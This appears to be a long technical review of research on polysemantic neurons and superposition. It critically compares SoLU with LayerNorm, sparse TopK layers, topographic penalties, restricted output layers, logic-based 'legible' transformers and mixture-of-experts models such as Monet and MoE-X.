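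This result supports the two-tier hypothesis, but the algebra would give a similar result even without a second tier. Whenever a layer has little activity, LayerNorm enlarges what remains, whether it represents useful features or noise. The experiment covers only one neuron. It shows that this neuron, which has one clear meaning, carries a lot of unrelated activity into the next step, but not that the network uses that activity.

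If the hypothesis is right, it matters which features end up in the second tier. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* asks whether the features that get their own neurons are the most common or important ones, and its author would have more confidence in SoLU if they were. Scherlis and colleagues' theory of capacity suggests they might be, since important features get whole dimensions first in their model. Even so, Elhage and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining features are essential to the network's performance and harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model. They warn that someone who looked only at the activations after SoLU could wrongly believe they had understood every feature. They still consider SoLU an improvement because it lets them understand many features they could not understand before.

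### Later searches for hidden features

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the SoLU paper, listed this question among the open problems in *200 COP in MI* and suggested three places to look in a one-layer SoLU model:

- how much LayerNorm's rescaling varies between inputs
- neurons with low activations before LayerNorm but a large effect on the output
- tokens for which the MLP layer as a whole has a large effect but no single neuron does

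Bagiński and colleagues tried all three in their hackathon search for small but important activations. The rescaling varied with the length and content of the prompt. The two-tier hypothesis requires some variation, but so would almost any account of what LayerNorm does.

Their search for features spread over many neurons was more relevant. They gave each token a high score if deleting the layer's activations at that token raised the loss a lot and no neuron stood out from the average. If LayerNorm were restoring spread-out features, it should have enlarged the activations more at high-scoring tokens than at random ones. They found no difference. They concluded that they had no compelling evidence for the hypothesis but had not settled the question, and they were unsure whether their experiments would have revealed such features.

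By contrast, *Minor interpretability exploration 2*, an informal comparison of many activation functions in toy networks, found that SoLU produced less superposition than ReLU when features were sparse, but much more "low-level superposition". This resembles the pattern that Elhage and colleagues suspect in language models, although a toy network trained to reconstruct features may not behave like a language model.

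### Other reasons the LayerNorm might help

The team added the LayerNorm because they thought it might fix problems with activation size and make training easier. They now believe that hidden superposition explains at least part of the improvement.

A LayerNorm in this position also helps ordinary transformers. In *NormFormer* (2021), Shleifer, Weston and Ott added one after the GELU in each MLP layer, along with several other changes. They removed the changes one at a time from a model with 125 million parameters, keeping the total training time fixed. The full version had a perplexity of 15.88 (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). Perplexity rose to 16.14 without the LayerNorm after the GELU, and to 16.37 with none of the changes. They attribute the benefit of their changes to more balanced training, because early layers in ordinary transformers receive much larger gradients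 than later ones. They did not examine whether the neurons became more or less polysemantic.

The rise from 15.88 to 16.14 corresponds to an increase of about 0.016 in the loss, which is between a tenth and a quarter of the 0.07 to 0.14 that SoLU seems to have added. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and architectures, but it suggests that LayerNorm's general benefit to transformers is too small to explain the whole recovery.

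However, SoLU makes activations much smaller than GELU does at the start of training, when the inputs to a layer's neurons are all fairly close to zero. GELU multiplies each input by about one half, whereas SoLU multiplies it by about 1/n, where n is the number of neurons in the layer. With 3,072 neurons, SoLU's outputs start about 1,500 times smaller. LayerNorm corrects this problem immediately. The problem gets worse in wider layers, so it, like superposition, might explain why larger models lost more performance without LayerNorm.

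The difficulty can persist after training begins, even if every neuron is monosemantic. In a layer of this size, SoLU shrinks a lone value of 4 to almost nothing but leaves most of a lone value of 10. LayerNorm rescales both output vectors to the same length, so it would help the network use a moderately active feature that has its own neuron. The recovery in performance therefore doesn't require features to share neurons.

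Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm and GELU instead of SoLU. This model completes the four combinations of GELU or SoLU with or without the extra LayerNorm, but they did not report its loss.

| Activation function | Without the extra LayerNorm | With the extra LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | The ordinary model | Loss not reported; ratings about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models |
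| SoLU | Performs like a model 30% to 50% smaller; neurons seemed much more interpretable | Performs like a model of about the same size; higher ratings at most sizes |

The missing loss matters for two reasons. If the extra LayerNorm improved the GELU model as much as it improved the SoLU model, there would be no reason to think it was undoing SoLU's effect on mixing. If it improved the GELU model at all, the comparison between SoLU models and ordinary ones was slightly unfair, because only the SoLU models had it. Based on Shleifer and colleagues' figure of 0.016, a fairer comparison might put SoLU behind by the equivalent of about 8% of model size.

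The ratings for this GELU model are also puzzling, because LayerNorm should not have made its neurons look easier to interpret if it only let hidden features through. LayerNorm may also make neurons compete through the shared standard deviation, even without SoLU. But the ratings cover only 60 neurons from a single model, so its halfway position is uncertain.

Elhage and colleagues call the recovery in performance "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for preferring superposition to other explanations of polysemanticity. They argue that performance falls because SoLU discourages superposition and returns because LayerNorm allows it again. Their argument depends on the assumption that superposition, not the size of the activations, caused these changes. If that assumption is wrong, the evidence for both hidden features and superposition is weaker.

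Some evidence, independent of LayerNorm, suggests that a language model's MLP layer can do more when several functions share a neuron. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of an 8,192-neuron layer from a transformer trained to have few neurons active at once. The smaller layer's normalized squared error was 0.078. Unless many of the original neurons were redundant, the smaller layer must have combined several of their functions in each neuron. This makes the benefit of sharing more plausible, but does not establish that SoLU models share neurons through LayerNorm.

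### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Several fairly simple experiments could help. The first is to train a SoLU model that multiplies its activations by a constant instead of applying LayerNorm. The constant would make activations larger on average, but would not scale up tokens with small activations more than others. If this restored most of the lost performance, the main problem would have been the overall size of the activations.

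A second option is to train with LayerNorm and remove it afterwards. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this in GPT-2 Small by replacing the standard deviation, which LayerNorm calculates separately for each token, with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model irreparably. But when Heimersheim changed the LayerNorms gradually and continued training between changes, the final loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model with the same extra training and its LayerNorms intact. On a second set of texts, the difference in loss was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is like reducing the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

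Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. On the kind of text used for the extra training, the loss was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than for models that had the same extra training. Training for longer did not close the gap. Most of what LayerNorm contributes to these models therefore seems to be needed only during training.

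The one clear exception was the "confidence neurons" in GPT-2's last MLP layer, which have large outgoing weights but affect all possible next tokens about equally. They appear to change the size of the residual stream, so that the final LayerNorm makes the model's predictions more or less certain. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activation of any of the three main confidence neurons with its average raised the loss. After Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm, the same replacement had no effect, and the model had become overconfident. This shows that a trained network can use LayerNorm's division as part of its computation, and that holding the divisor constant can reveal when it does.

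These results don't directly test the SoLU hypothesis, because GPT-2's LayerNorms act on the residual stream and not on the neurons' outputs. Heimersheim notes that the extra LayerNorm in SoLU models has a different purpose and an unrelated effect on interpretability. But the same method should work on SoLU models. Researchers could fix the extra LayerNorm's divisor and briefly continue training. If that LayerNorm mainly helped with training, the model should lose little performance. If the model depends on it to enlarge the neurons' outputs on tokens where they are small, the loss should stay higher.

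Even the second result would not prove that the quiet tokens contain mixed features, because LayerNorm also enlarges weak activations in monosemantic neurons. Researchers would need to delete all but the strongest activations on each token, keeping LayerNorm's mean and divisor at their original values, and see whether the loss rises sharply. Running the same test on a GELU model with the extra LayerNorm would show whether SoLU made the network rely more on weak activations.

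None of the work described here includes these three experiments on a SoLU model. The claim that LayerNorm restores mixed features therefore remains a plausible explanation with some direct support, mainly from the neuron for "left" and "right".

### Mixing in the residual stream and attention heads

Mixing could also move out of the MLP layer. SoLU acts only on MLP neurons, so nothing in its design discourages superposition in the residual stream or in attention. Elhage and colleagues expect even stronger pressure for superposition in the residual stream, because it has no activation function to encourage features to align with the axes.

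*200 COP in MI* gives a simple reason to expect superposition in the residual stream and attention heads. GPT-2 Small distinguishes about 50,000 tokens using a residual stream with only 768 dimensions. Each attention head moves information between tokens through a 64-dimensional vector. Some heads copy earlier tokens, so those 64 dimensions must identify which of the 50,000 tokens is being copied.

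Attention heads can also mix functions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) proposes that one head may combine several simpler operations and that one operation may be spread over several heads. It cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found features in attention layer outputs that several heads produced together, and an artificial example in which two heads carried out five operations. Some operations do seem to have a head mostly to themselves, much as some features have their own neurons.

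All this occurs in ordinary models, so showing relocation would require finding more of it in a SoLU model than in a matching GELU model. Nanda has already trained suitable pairs with one to four layers. The models in each pair have different activation functions but start from the same weights and are trained on the same data in the same order.

Brown and colleagues joined models from the three- and four-layer pairs. Joining a SoLU model to a GELU model, in either order, gave a higher loss than joining two identical GELU models, so they argue that the two kinds of residual stream differ. But they also conjecture that SoLU reduces what a layer can represent, which fits features being lost better than features moving into the stream. The experiment didn't count features or measure their overlap, so extra mixing in the stream remains possible.

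## Sparse activations, spatial penalties and restricted output layers

SoLU shrinks weak activations but does not remove them, so a later LayerNorm can enlarge them again. A stricter design allows only a few neurons to be active on each token and sets the rest to zero. In the extreme case, only one neuron can be active at a time, so the layer cannot represent features as overlapping combinations of neurons. Bricken and colleagues still found polysemantic neurons in language models trained this way.

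They had expected a different problem, that a model without superposition might predict much worse, though its monosemantic neurons would still make it valuable for research. After several attempts to force sparse activity, they called the approach "fundamentally non-viable". Their section on these experiments gives no losses, layer widths or ratings, so their case rests largely on an argument about cross-entropy.

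### Why cross-entropy rewards a mixed neuron

In Bricken and colleagues' four-feature example, the mixed neuron has only a slightly lower cross-entropy loss, but its advantage is much larger when there are more possible next tokens.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common features, exactly one is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and no other information about the input. For two of the features, A and B, the losses are:

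| The neuron activates for | Loss when A is present | Loss when B is present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | ln 999 ≈ 6.9 | 3.5 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.69 |

Without the other 998 features, a silent neuron would mean that B was present, so a neuron that responded only to A would predict both tokens perfectly.

Adding more features to the neuron lowers the overall loss further. If it activates for a fraction p of the features, the average loss over all 1,000 is

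ln 1000 − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H(p) measures how much the neuron's state reveals about the input, and is largest when p is one half. The neuron with the lowest loss therefore activates for 500 unrelated features, with a loss of 6.21. A monosemantic neuron has a loss of 6.90, because it is inactive on 999 inputs out of 1,000, and its inactivity rules out only one token.

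The same reasoning applies to a layer in which exactly one neuron is active at a time. With 512 neurons and 5,120 equally common features, giving each neuron ten features results in a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. If 511 neurons have one feature each and the last has the remaining 4,609, the loss is about 7.6. Squared error is 0.9 in both cases, so it favors neither arrangement. Bricken and colleagues think sparsity can work in their sparse autoencoder, even though it failed in the language model, because the autoencoder minimizes squared error.

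As in the four-feature example, the argument depends on a shortage of neurons. Allowing only one active neuron makes the shortage as severe as possible, because 512 neurons can signal only 512 different things. Two active neurons could signal about 131,000, one for each possible pair. So the experiment removes superposition but creates a strong new reason for neurons to be polysemantic.

The example also leaves out the rest of the network. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past the MLP layer, so the model may be able to distinguish A from B without the neuron. Sharing the neuron would then harm performance even less.

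### Wide layers with few active neurons

If a shortage of neurons is the problem, sparse activity should work better in wider layers. *Sparse Transformer* tests this with a five-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons for a residual stream of 256 dimensions, or 32 per dimension instead of the usual four. The layer keeps only the eight largest activations on each token:

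MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

This is a hard limit, unlike an L1 penalty, which only discourages activity and can itself lock two features onto one neuron.

To rate the neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons based on the texts that activated it most. It then used each description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

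| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Width alone helped a little, and sparsity helped much more. The active examples were mostly strong activations, so this test could miss some weak, mixed responses. But the researchers also examined 20 random neurons at several activation levels, a more demanding check than the original SoLU ratings, and found a specific concept for each, such as verbs about planning or the moral at the end of a story.

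This is good evidence that sparse activity can produce interpretable neurons in a model trained with cross-entropy. It doesn't show that the same design would work on ordinary text, because children's stories probably contain far fewer features. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the ordinary model's loss. The limit applies only to MLP neurons, so the residual stream may still be in superposition.

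The researchers trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons. From the trend, they estimate that widening the layer about 2.3 times makes up for cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8. But in the widest and sparsest model, 23% of the neurons almost never activated, so widening a layer does not always add usable neurons.

Mixing returned in the smaller, dense layer trained to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron combined the functions of about 150 sparse neurons, so each sparse neuron's function must have been spread over about 19 dense neurons on average.

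*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar limit to layer outputs instead of the neurons inside each MLP. All but the last two layers kept only 64 active entries out of 1,024 or 2,048. This makes the residual stream sparse, which neither SoLU nor *Sparse Transformer* is designed to do.

Entropy measures how widely each entry's activity is spread over the vocabulary. In the ordinary 24-layer models, it was about 9.4 in the earliest layers and 8 to 9 near the output. In the sparse layers it was 6 to 7, the entropy of an entry that responds equally to between 400 and 1,100 of the 32,000 tokens. Lower entropy means an entry responds to fewer tokens, but those tokens need not be related, so an entry that responded only to "apple" and "Tuesday" would have very low entropy.

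The sparse models also predicted text less accurately. Perplexity rose from 11.76 to 14.96 in the narrower 24-layer model and from 9.33 to 11.63 in the wider one. The wider model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, although Takahashi and colleagues describe benchmark accuracy as largely unchanged. Some of the drop in entropy could therefore come from the models losing features.

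### Placing similar units next to each other

Another approach puts no limit on activity and instead encourages neighboring units to be similar. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, introduced a penalty for this, inspired by the way nearby cells in the brain tend to have similar functions. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether it also reduces mixing. They gave each unit a place on a grid and added this term to the loss:

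α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum runs over pairs of neighbors, wᵢ is the list of weights into unit i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They trained vision transformers on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training images in 100 classes, and did three runs at each strength. The penalty applied to the 384 outputs of each attention block. No nonlinear function acts on these outputs, so they are not neurons in the strict sense.

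| α | Causal ratio | Selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

To calculate the causal ratio, Ranka and colleagues found the 16 units that responded most to a class, such as a breed of dog. They copied those units' activations from an image of that class into an image of another class and measured how much the output changed. They divided that change by the change from copying 16 random units. Selectivity is 1 if a unit responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. A unit that responded equally to about 34 of the 100 classes and not to the rest would score 0.234.

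With the penalty, the 16 units most active for a class had more influence on the output relative to random units, but they were no more selective. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty gathers circuits into local clusters without separating the features in each unit. The clusters are not very local, though. The penalty reduced the average distance between the 16 units only from 10.60 to 9.95 grid steps, compared with 10.62 for random units.

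There is little reason to expect this penalty to reduce mixing. Rearranging the units of a trained network can lower the penalty without changing what any unit responds to. Making the weights of neighboring units more similar may even make those units respond to the same mixture.

Ranka and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations. With the strongest penalty, the average number of active autoencoder features fell from 1,274 to 1,134. This may reflect less superposition, or the models may have represented less. Accuracy alone accounted for 72% of the variation in this number across the nine models, and the strongest penalty reduced accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. An autoencoder with over 1,000 features active at once is also hardly sparse, and the count conflicts with the paper's statement that only 32 could be active. The loss of accuracy cannot explain the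 whole change in the causal ratio, which had already risen to 2.27 at the weaker penalty, where accuracy did not fall.

### Output layers that cannot untangle features

In most networks, later layers can partly separate the features in a mixed unit by combining it with other units. The output layer of the image classifier in *QPM* (2025) can do very little of this. An optimization procedure assigns each class about five units from a small set, and the class's score is the sum of their activations. Every weight is 0 or 1, so the output layer cannot subtract one unit from another.

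Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, argue that this design rules out superposition in the final units, yet the units remain polysemantic. In one network, a single unit responded to both white seabirds and sparrows. Two concepts that activate the same unit have the same direction, not just overlapping ones, so that unit alone cannot distinguish them. By the standard of Shi and colleagues, who require superposed features to be recoverable, this is polysemanticity without superposition. The claim applies only to concepts, however. The network still represents hundreds of classes as overlapping sets of units, and it has far more classes than units.

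The mixing comes from the training objective. Norrenbrock and colleagues trained one network with 50 final units on 200 bird species and 196 car models. Each class uses five units, so each unit serves about 40 classes, and training rewards it for activating whenever any of them appears. It may be impossible to find one property that all 40 share and other classes lack. It is easier to detect a few simpler properties that together cover the 40 classes.

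To separate these properties, the researchers froze the network and looked at which neurons in earlier layers were active when a given final unit responded. They grouped the images by these patterns, choosing the number of groups with a statistical criterion, and treated each group as a concept. They then connected each class only to the concepts its images showed.

They found an average of 2.6 concepts per unit in networks trained on birds and 4.9 in those trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The average was above two in every configuration they tried. These counts may be too high, because the method assumes bell-shaped groups and could count one irregularly shaped group as two.

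The mixture of birds and cars is a better test, because the two share almost no visual properties apart from color. Before the split, only 62% of the pairs of classes that shared a unit came from the same dataset, not far above the roughly 50% expected from random assignment. After the split, all such pairs did. The earlier layers had therefore kept birds and cars apart, and the final units combined them. This differs from the relocation suspected in SoLU models, because here the mixing is in the units that researchers are meant to interpret.

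The mixing did make the predictions less specific. Norrenbrock and colleagues used each network to produce lists of likely classes, long enough to include the correct class in a chosen share of cases. With that share set at 88% on ImageNet, splitting the units made the lists 34% shorter, because a unit no longer raised the scores of classes that shared none of the concepts present. But cross-entropy rose only from 1.35 to 1.36, so training on it would have put almost no pressure on the network to separate these concepts.

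### Transformers built from logical operations

Mark Oskin's "legible transformers" restrict what each unit can compute. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), each MLP unit takes two inputs between 0 and 1,

A = sigmoid(W_a x) and B = sigmoid(W_b x)

and outputs either A × B, meaning "A and B", or A × (1 − B), meaning "A but not B". The values that attention heads move between tokens have the same form. Oskin had introduced the MLP units in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), where they slightly reduced performance on grammar and needed some ordinary units alongside them to keep training stable.

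An input that stays near one half says little about whether a feature is present. Oskin therefore added a penalty of v(1 − v) for each input value v, which is zero only when v is 0 or 1. This backfired. Most of the MLP inputs became stuck at a constant value, and only 2% still worked as clear detectors. The average penalty for an input with mean μ is

μ(1 − μ) − variance

which is zero for an input stuck at 0 or 1, as well as for a useful one that switches between them. A second penalty on inputs that hardly vary fixed much of the problem. Oskin also let each unit learn its own blend of the logical operation and GELU. In the resulting model, 78% of MLP inputs and 50% of attention channels were "selective", meaning that they varied with the text and were close to 0 or 1 more than half the time.

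An input can be selective without being monosemantic. For example, one that switched on cleanly for both base64 and Korean text would count as selective. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) looked at what activated selective attention channels in earlier models and found that only about half had a clear meaning. One responded most to "regardless", "going", "the" and "not". In the later model, only 39% of the MLP units promoted tokens from a category that Oskin could name. This rose to 65% after also translating the units' outputs from each layer's own coordinates.

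Many concepts were also still spread over several units, even though each unit performed a defined operation. To measure this, Oskin removed the output of all the "A and B" units in a layer and restored it a few directions at a time. In the first layer, four directions recovered 95% of the lost performance. In two of the last three layers, the same recovery took about 256. Single units could detect simple properties of tokens, such as whether a token was a line break, but a pattern for the boundaries of clauses and sentences was spread over 21 units, and no single unit reproduced it.

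Oskin trained only one 125-million-parameter model for each design. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the 78% model scored 23.2% and an ordinary model scored 25.4%, which Oskin considers equal performance. But in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), Oskin trained an ordinary model of similar size eight times, and the five successful runs scored between 24.8% and 27.4%. The 78% model may therefore be slightly worse, although the training settings may have differed.

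The three failed runs predicted text worse than the successful runs and used fewer than half as many dimensions in their early layers, yet their units looked easier to read. The weights in the failed runs identified 41% to 49% of the inputs that drove each unit most strongly, compared with 34% to 38% in the successful runs.

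## Networks divided into experts

All the designs so far run the same neurons on every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) divides an MLP layer into several smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Developers adopted this design because it reduces the computation needed to run large language models. It might also reduce mixing, because an expert that receives only some kinds of text has fewer features to represent. In existing models, single neurons in experts detect concepts better than those in dense models, which use all their weights on every token. But part of this advantage comes from how researchers made the comparison, and some mixing may remain in how the model chooses experts.

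### How routing might reduce mixing

A small component called the router gives every expert a score for the current token. It keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1. With M experts, the layer's output is

MoE(x) = g₁E₁(x) + … + g_M E_M(x)

where gᵢ is zero for every expert the router did not choose. In most models the router is a single matrix, so each expert's score depends on one direction in the residual stream.

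Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that such a layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP containing the neurons of all the experts, each multiplied by its expert's weight. Its activity is sparse, like that of the layer in *Sparse Transformer*, except that neurons switch off in whole blocks.

Suppose an ordinary layer has 2,000 neurons for 8,000 features, or four features per neuron. If researchers replace it with eight experts of 2,000 neurons each, and the router divides the features evenly, each expert has 2,000 neurons for 1,000 features. But a dense layer with the same total of 16,000 neurons would also have enough for every feature. If researchers instead split the original 2,000 neurons into eight experts of 250, each expert still has four features per neuron. Dividing a layer limits which features can share a neuron,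 but does not remove the shortage of neurons. The main benefit of routing is that a model can have many more neurons without running them all on every token, so comparisons with dense models can match either the total number of parameters or only the number active on each token.

### Toy mixtures with known features

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) adapted Elhage and colleagues' copying task. Each expert has its own compressed layer, and a router chooses which experts to use. As in the original task, the compressed units are dimensions, not neurons. The paper uses "monosemantic" to mean that a feature's direction does not overlap with others, even if it does not line up with an axis.

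In one test, 20 features of declining importance had to pass through six dimensions, either in a dense network or in a mixture of three experts with two dimensions each. Features in different experts could not interfere with each other, but the mixture represented fewer features than the dense network, eight instead of ten.

Chaudhari and colleagues then used 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total. They compared a dense network with mixtures of 4, 10 and 20 experts, of which 1, 2 and 5 were active at a time. Their measure of superposition is the average number of features per dimension:

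(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

Here m is the number of dimensions in each expert, and ‖Wᵉ‖², the sum of expert e's squared weights, is roughly the number of features that expert represents. The dense network had more features per dimension than the mixtures, where the ratio fell towards one as the number of experts rose.

The part of this trend that depends on the number of experts is uncertain. Dividing by k is correct if pₑ is the probability that expert e is active, because those probabilities sum to k. But Chaudhari and colleagues also describe pₑ as the expert's average router weight, and those weights sum to 1. If they used the weights, the results for the two larger mixtures are too low by factors of 2 and 5. This would not affect the comparison between the dense network and the mixture of four experts, because only one of the four is active at a time.

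The dense network also had a lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts rose. So at equal total size, the mixtures had less superposition but copied the features less accurately.

In a second set of experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues kept the active size equal and added experts, which gave the mixtures more dimensions in total. The average loss fell as the number of experts rose. These networks had only two or three features and one active expert. The sharp boundaries between dropping, sharing and separating features seen in dense toy networks mostly became gradual changes. The researchers conclude that a mixture is not just a collection of small dense networks. However, training was less stable with a router, so ten runs per setting may not always have found the best arrangement, and this could also blur the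 boundaries.

Larger toy mixtures still had a lot of superposition. The researchers trained 100 networks, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature monosemantically and 387 represented only one. The average was about 0.7 monosemantic features per expert, although each expert had room for ten. Initializing the router to assign each expert a separate group of features raised the average to about 1.0.

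In theory, a mixture of experts could avoid superposition completely. Chaudhari and colleagues describe one with a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. If five of 100 features are present at a time, this takes about 75 million experts. The router must also recognize which five are present, which leaves most of the computation to the router. In these toy networks the router reads the original list of features, so it faces no interference, but a language model's router reads the residual stream, where features may already overlap.

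### Monet: 262,144 experts from shared halves

Most mixtures have far fewer experts than a language model has features, so an obvious step is to add more. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found some support for this in image classifiers by switching off one expert at a time and recording which classes lost accuracy. With more experts, the accuracy loss from removing each one was closer to being confined to a single class.

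Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built language models with 262,144 experts in every layer. To save memory, each layer stores only 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and combines them in every possible way. In one version, expert (i, j) is

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where the first half contains the incoming weights Uᵢ and the second the outgoing weights Vⱼ. Another version splits each expert lengthwise, so that each half has some of the incoming and some of the outgoing weights.

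A forum explanation of the design, also titled *Monet*, shows that it has no more neurons than an ordinary transformer. In the smallest model, each of the 512 first halves has 12 neurons, for a total of 6,144, which is the usual four per dimension of the residual stream. The layer is therefore an ordinary MLP with forced sparsity, except that the router can also connect groups of neurons to different outgoing weights.

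Each group of 12 neurons therefore belongs to 512 experts. If one of those experts handles the names of US states, the other 511 use the same 12 neurons for their own functions. An expert could be monosemantic even if none of its neurons were. The router also chooses the two halves separately, so choosing experts (1, 3) and (2, 4) together would also activate (1, 4) and (2, 3). Park and colleagues give each layer several sets of routing choices, which makes it easier to avoid these unwanted pairs.

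The models performed slightly worse than dense models with about the same total number of parameters and the same training data. The better version averaged 0.453, 0.478 and 0.511 over eight benchmarks at its three sizes, compared with 0.463, 0.484 and 0.520 for the dense models. According to the forum explanation, *Monet* computes every neuron's activation before discarding most of them, so it takes at least as much computation as an ordinary MLP.

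Park and colleagues show many experts, each with one clear meaning. One responds to "Bay" in place names such as the Bay Area, and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". They also removed groups of experts to see which abilities the model lost. When they removed the experts for one programming language, the share of problems the model solved in that language within 100 attempts fell by 9 to 31 percentage points. The average loss in the other languages was only 0.6 to 1.8 points.

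These tests show that the model keeps some kinds of knowledge in separate experts, but a programming language contains many features, so an expert used only for Python could still mix unrelated ones. The forum explanation *Monet* also points out that no figure is given for how many of the experts have one clear meaning, so the examples could be unusually good.

It also identifies a conflict between giving each expert one feature and using all experts equally, because some features are much more common than others. Training usually encourages equal use, and Park and colleagues include a penalty for unequal use.

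### MoE-X and the chess tests

Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach with MoE-X, which has only eight large experts per layer and runs two at a time. They used ReLU to make activity inside each expert sparse and changed the router to select the experts with the fewest active neurons. Computing every expert's activations would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates how sparse they will be. The estimate treats an expert's incoming weights as random draws from normal distributions. The probability that a typical neuron will be active is then Φ(μ/σ), where μ and σ are the estimated mean and spread of the neurons' inputs for a given token, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The router chooses the two experts with the lowest probabilities.

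To measure interpretability, they trained models to predict the text of chess games, where the position on the board provides known features. For each feature of the board, they found the single unit that detected it best and calculated its F1 score, which combines the share of the unit's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. "Coverage" is the average F1 score over all the features. "Reconstruction" measures how well the units together recover the board.

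| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch, an ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

An ordinary mixture already had most of the advantage in coverage. Adding ReLU to it raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, and the special router then raised it only to 0.840. SoLU and Monet, both designed to be more interpretable, scored below the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's shared halves prevent its experts from working independently. The test may also use the wrong unit for Monet. For mixtures, it scores neurons multiplied by their router weights, but Park and colleagues' claims are about whole experts.

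The models in the table have the same number of active parameters, but the dense models have 4,096 neurons in a layer and MoE-X has 8 × 2,048 = 16,384. Coverage uses the best unit for each property, so having more units can raise it even if the typical unit is no more interpretable. In preliminary chess tests by Yang and colleagues, widening a dense layer to 8,192 neurons, without routing, raised coverage to 0.53, higher than that of any model in the table. The two sets of results may not be directly comparable, but they leave it unclear whether routing makes neurons more interpretable than an equally wide dense layer would.

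On ordinary text, the smaller MoE-X model had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for a dense model and 18.4 for the ordinary mixture. This comparison favors the mixtures, which used 180 million parameters per token against the dense model's 124 million. Yang and colleagues tested the interpretability of 1,000 random units with descriptions written by a language model, as in *Sparse Transformer*, but drew the activating examples equally from ten levels of activation. On this test, the smaller MoE-X model scored about as well as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and a larger one scored higher.

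### Experts with a single neuron

If large experts contain many features, making the experts as small as possible might separate those features. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained a small language model with 1,024 single-neuron experts in each of eight layers. They call these experts monosemantic by construction, because each one reads one direction in the residual stream and writes to one direction.

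Their own inspection does not support this description. They listed the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promoted most strongly. For only about 15% of experts, the words belonged to one clear category, such as numbers or European capitals. About 8% responded to one concept and promoted words for another, 12% handled very common tokens and tokenizer artifacts, and 65% were moderately polysemantic. A direction can serve several features, so limiting an expert to one direction does not limit it to one feature.

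Some of the clear experts affect the model's predictions. Blocking one that promotes words about time reduced the probability of such words by 34% on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But the expert may still have other functions, because the experiment measured only the category it was known to promote.

### Sparse probing of existing mixtures

None of these specialized models is in wide use, but ordinary mixtures are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used k-sparse probing to compare 12 existing language models, some dense and some mixtures. The comparison covered 58 concepts from grammar, computer code, LaTeX (a typesetting language) and ordinary text. Each concept had about 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it.

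For every layer of a dense model and every expert of a mixture, they trained classifiers that used between 1 and 64 neurons, and reported the best result for each concept. In the mixtures, one neuron was often nearly as good as 64. In the dense models, one neuron did much worse, and the results improved as the classifier used more. The gap between the two kinds of model was largest when the classifier used only one neuron.

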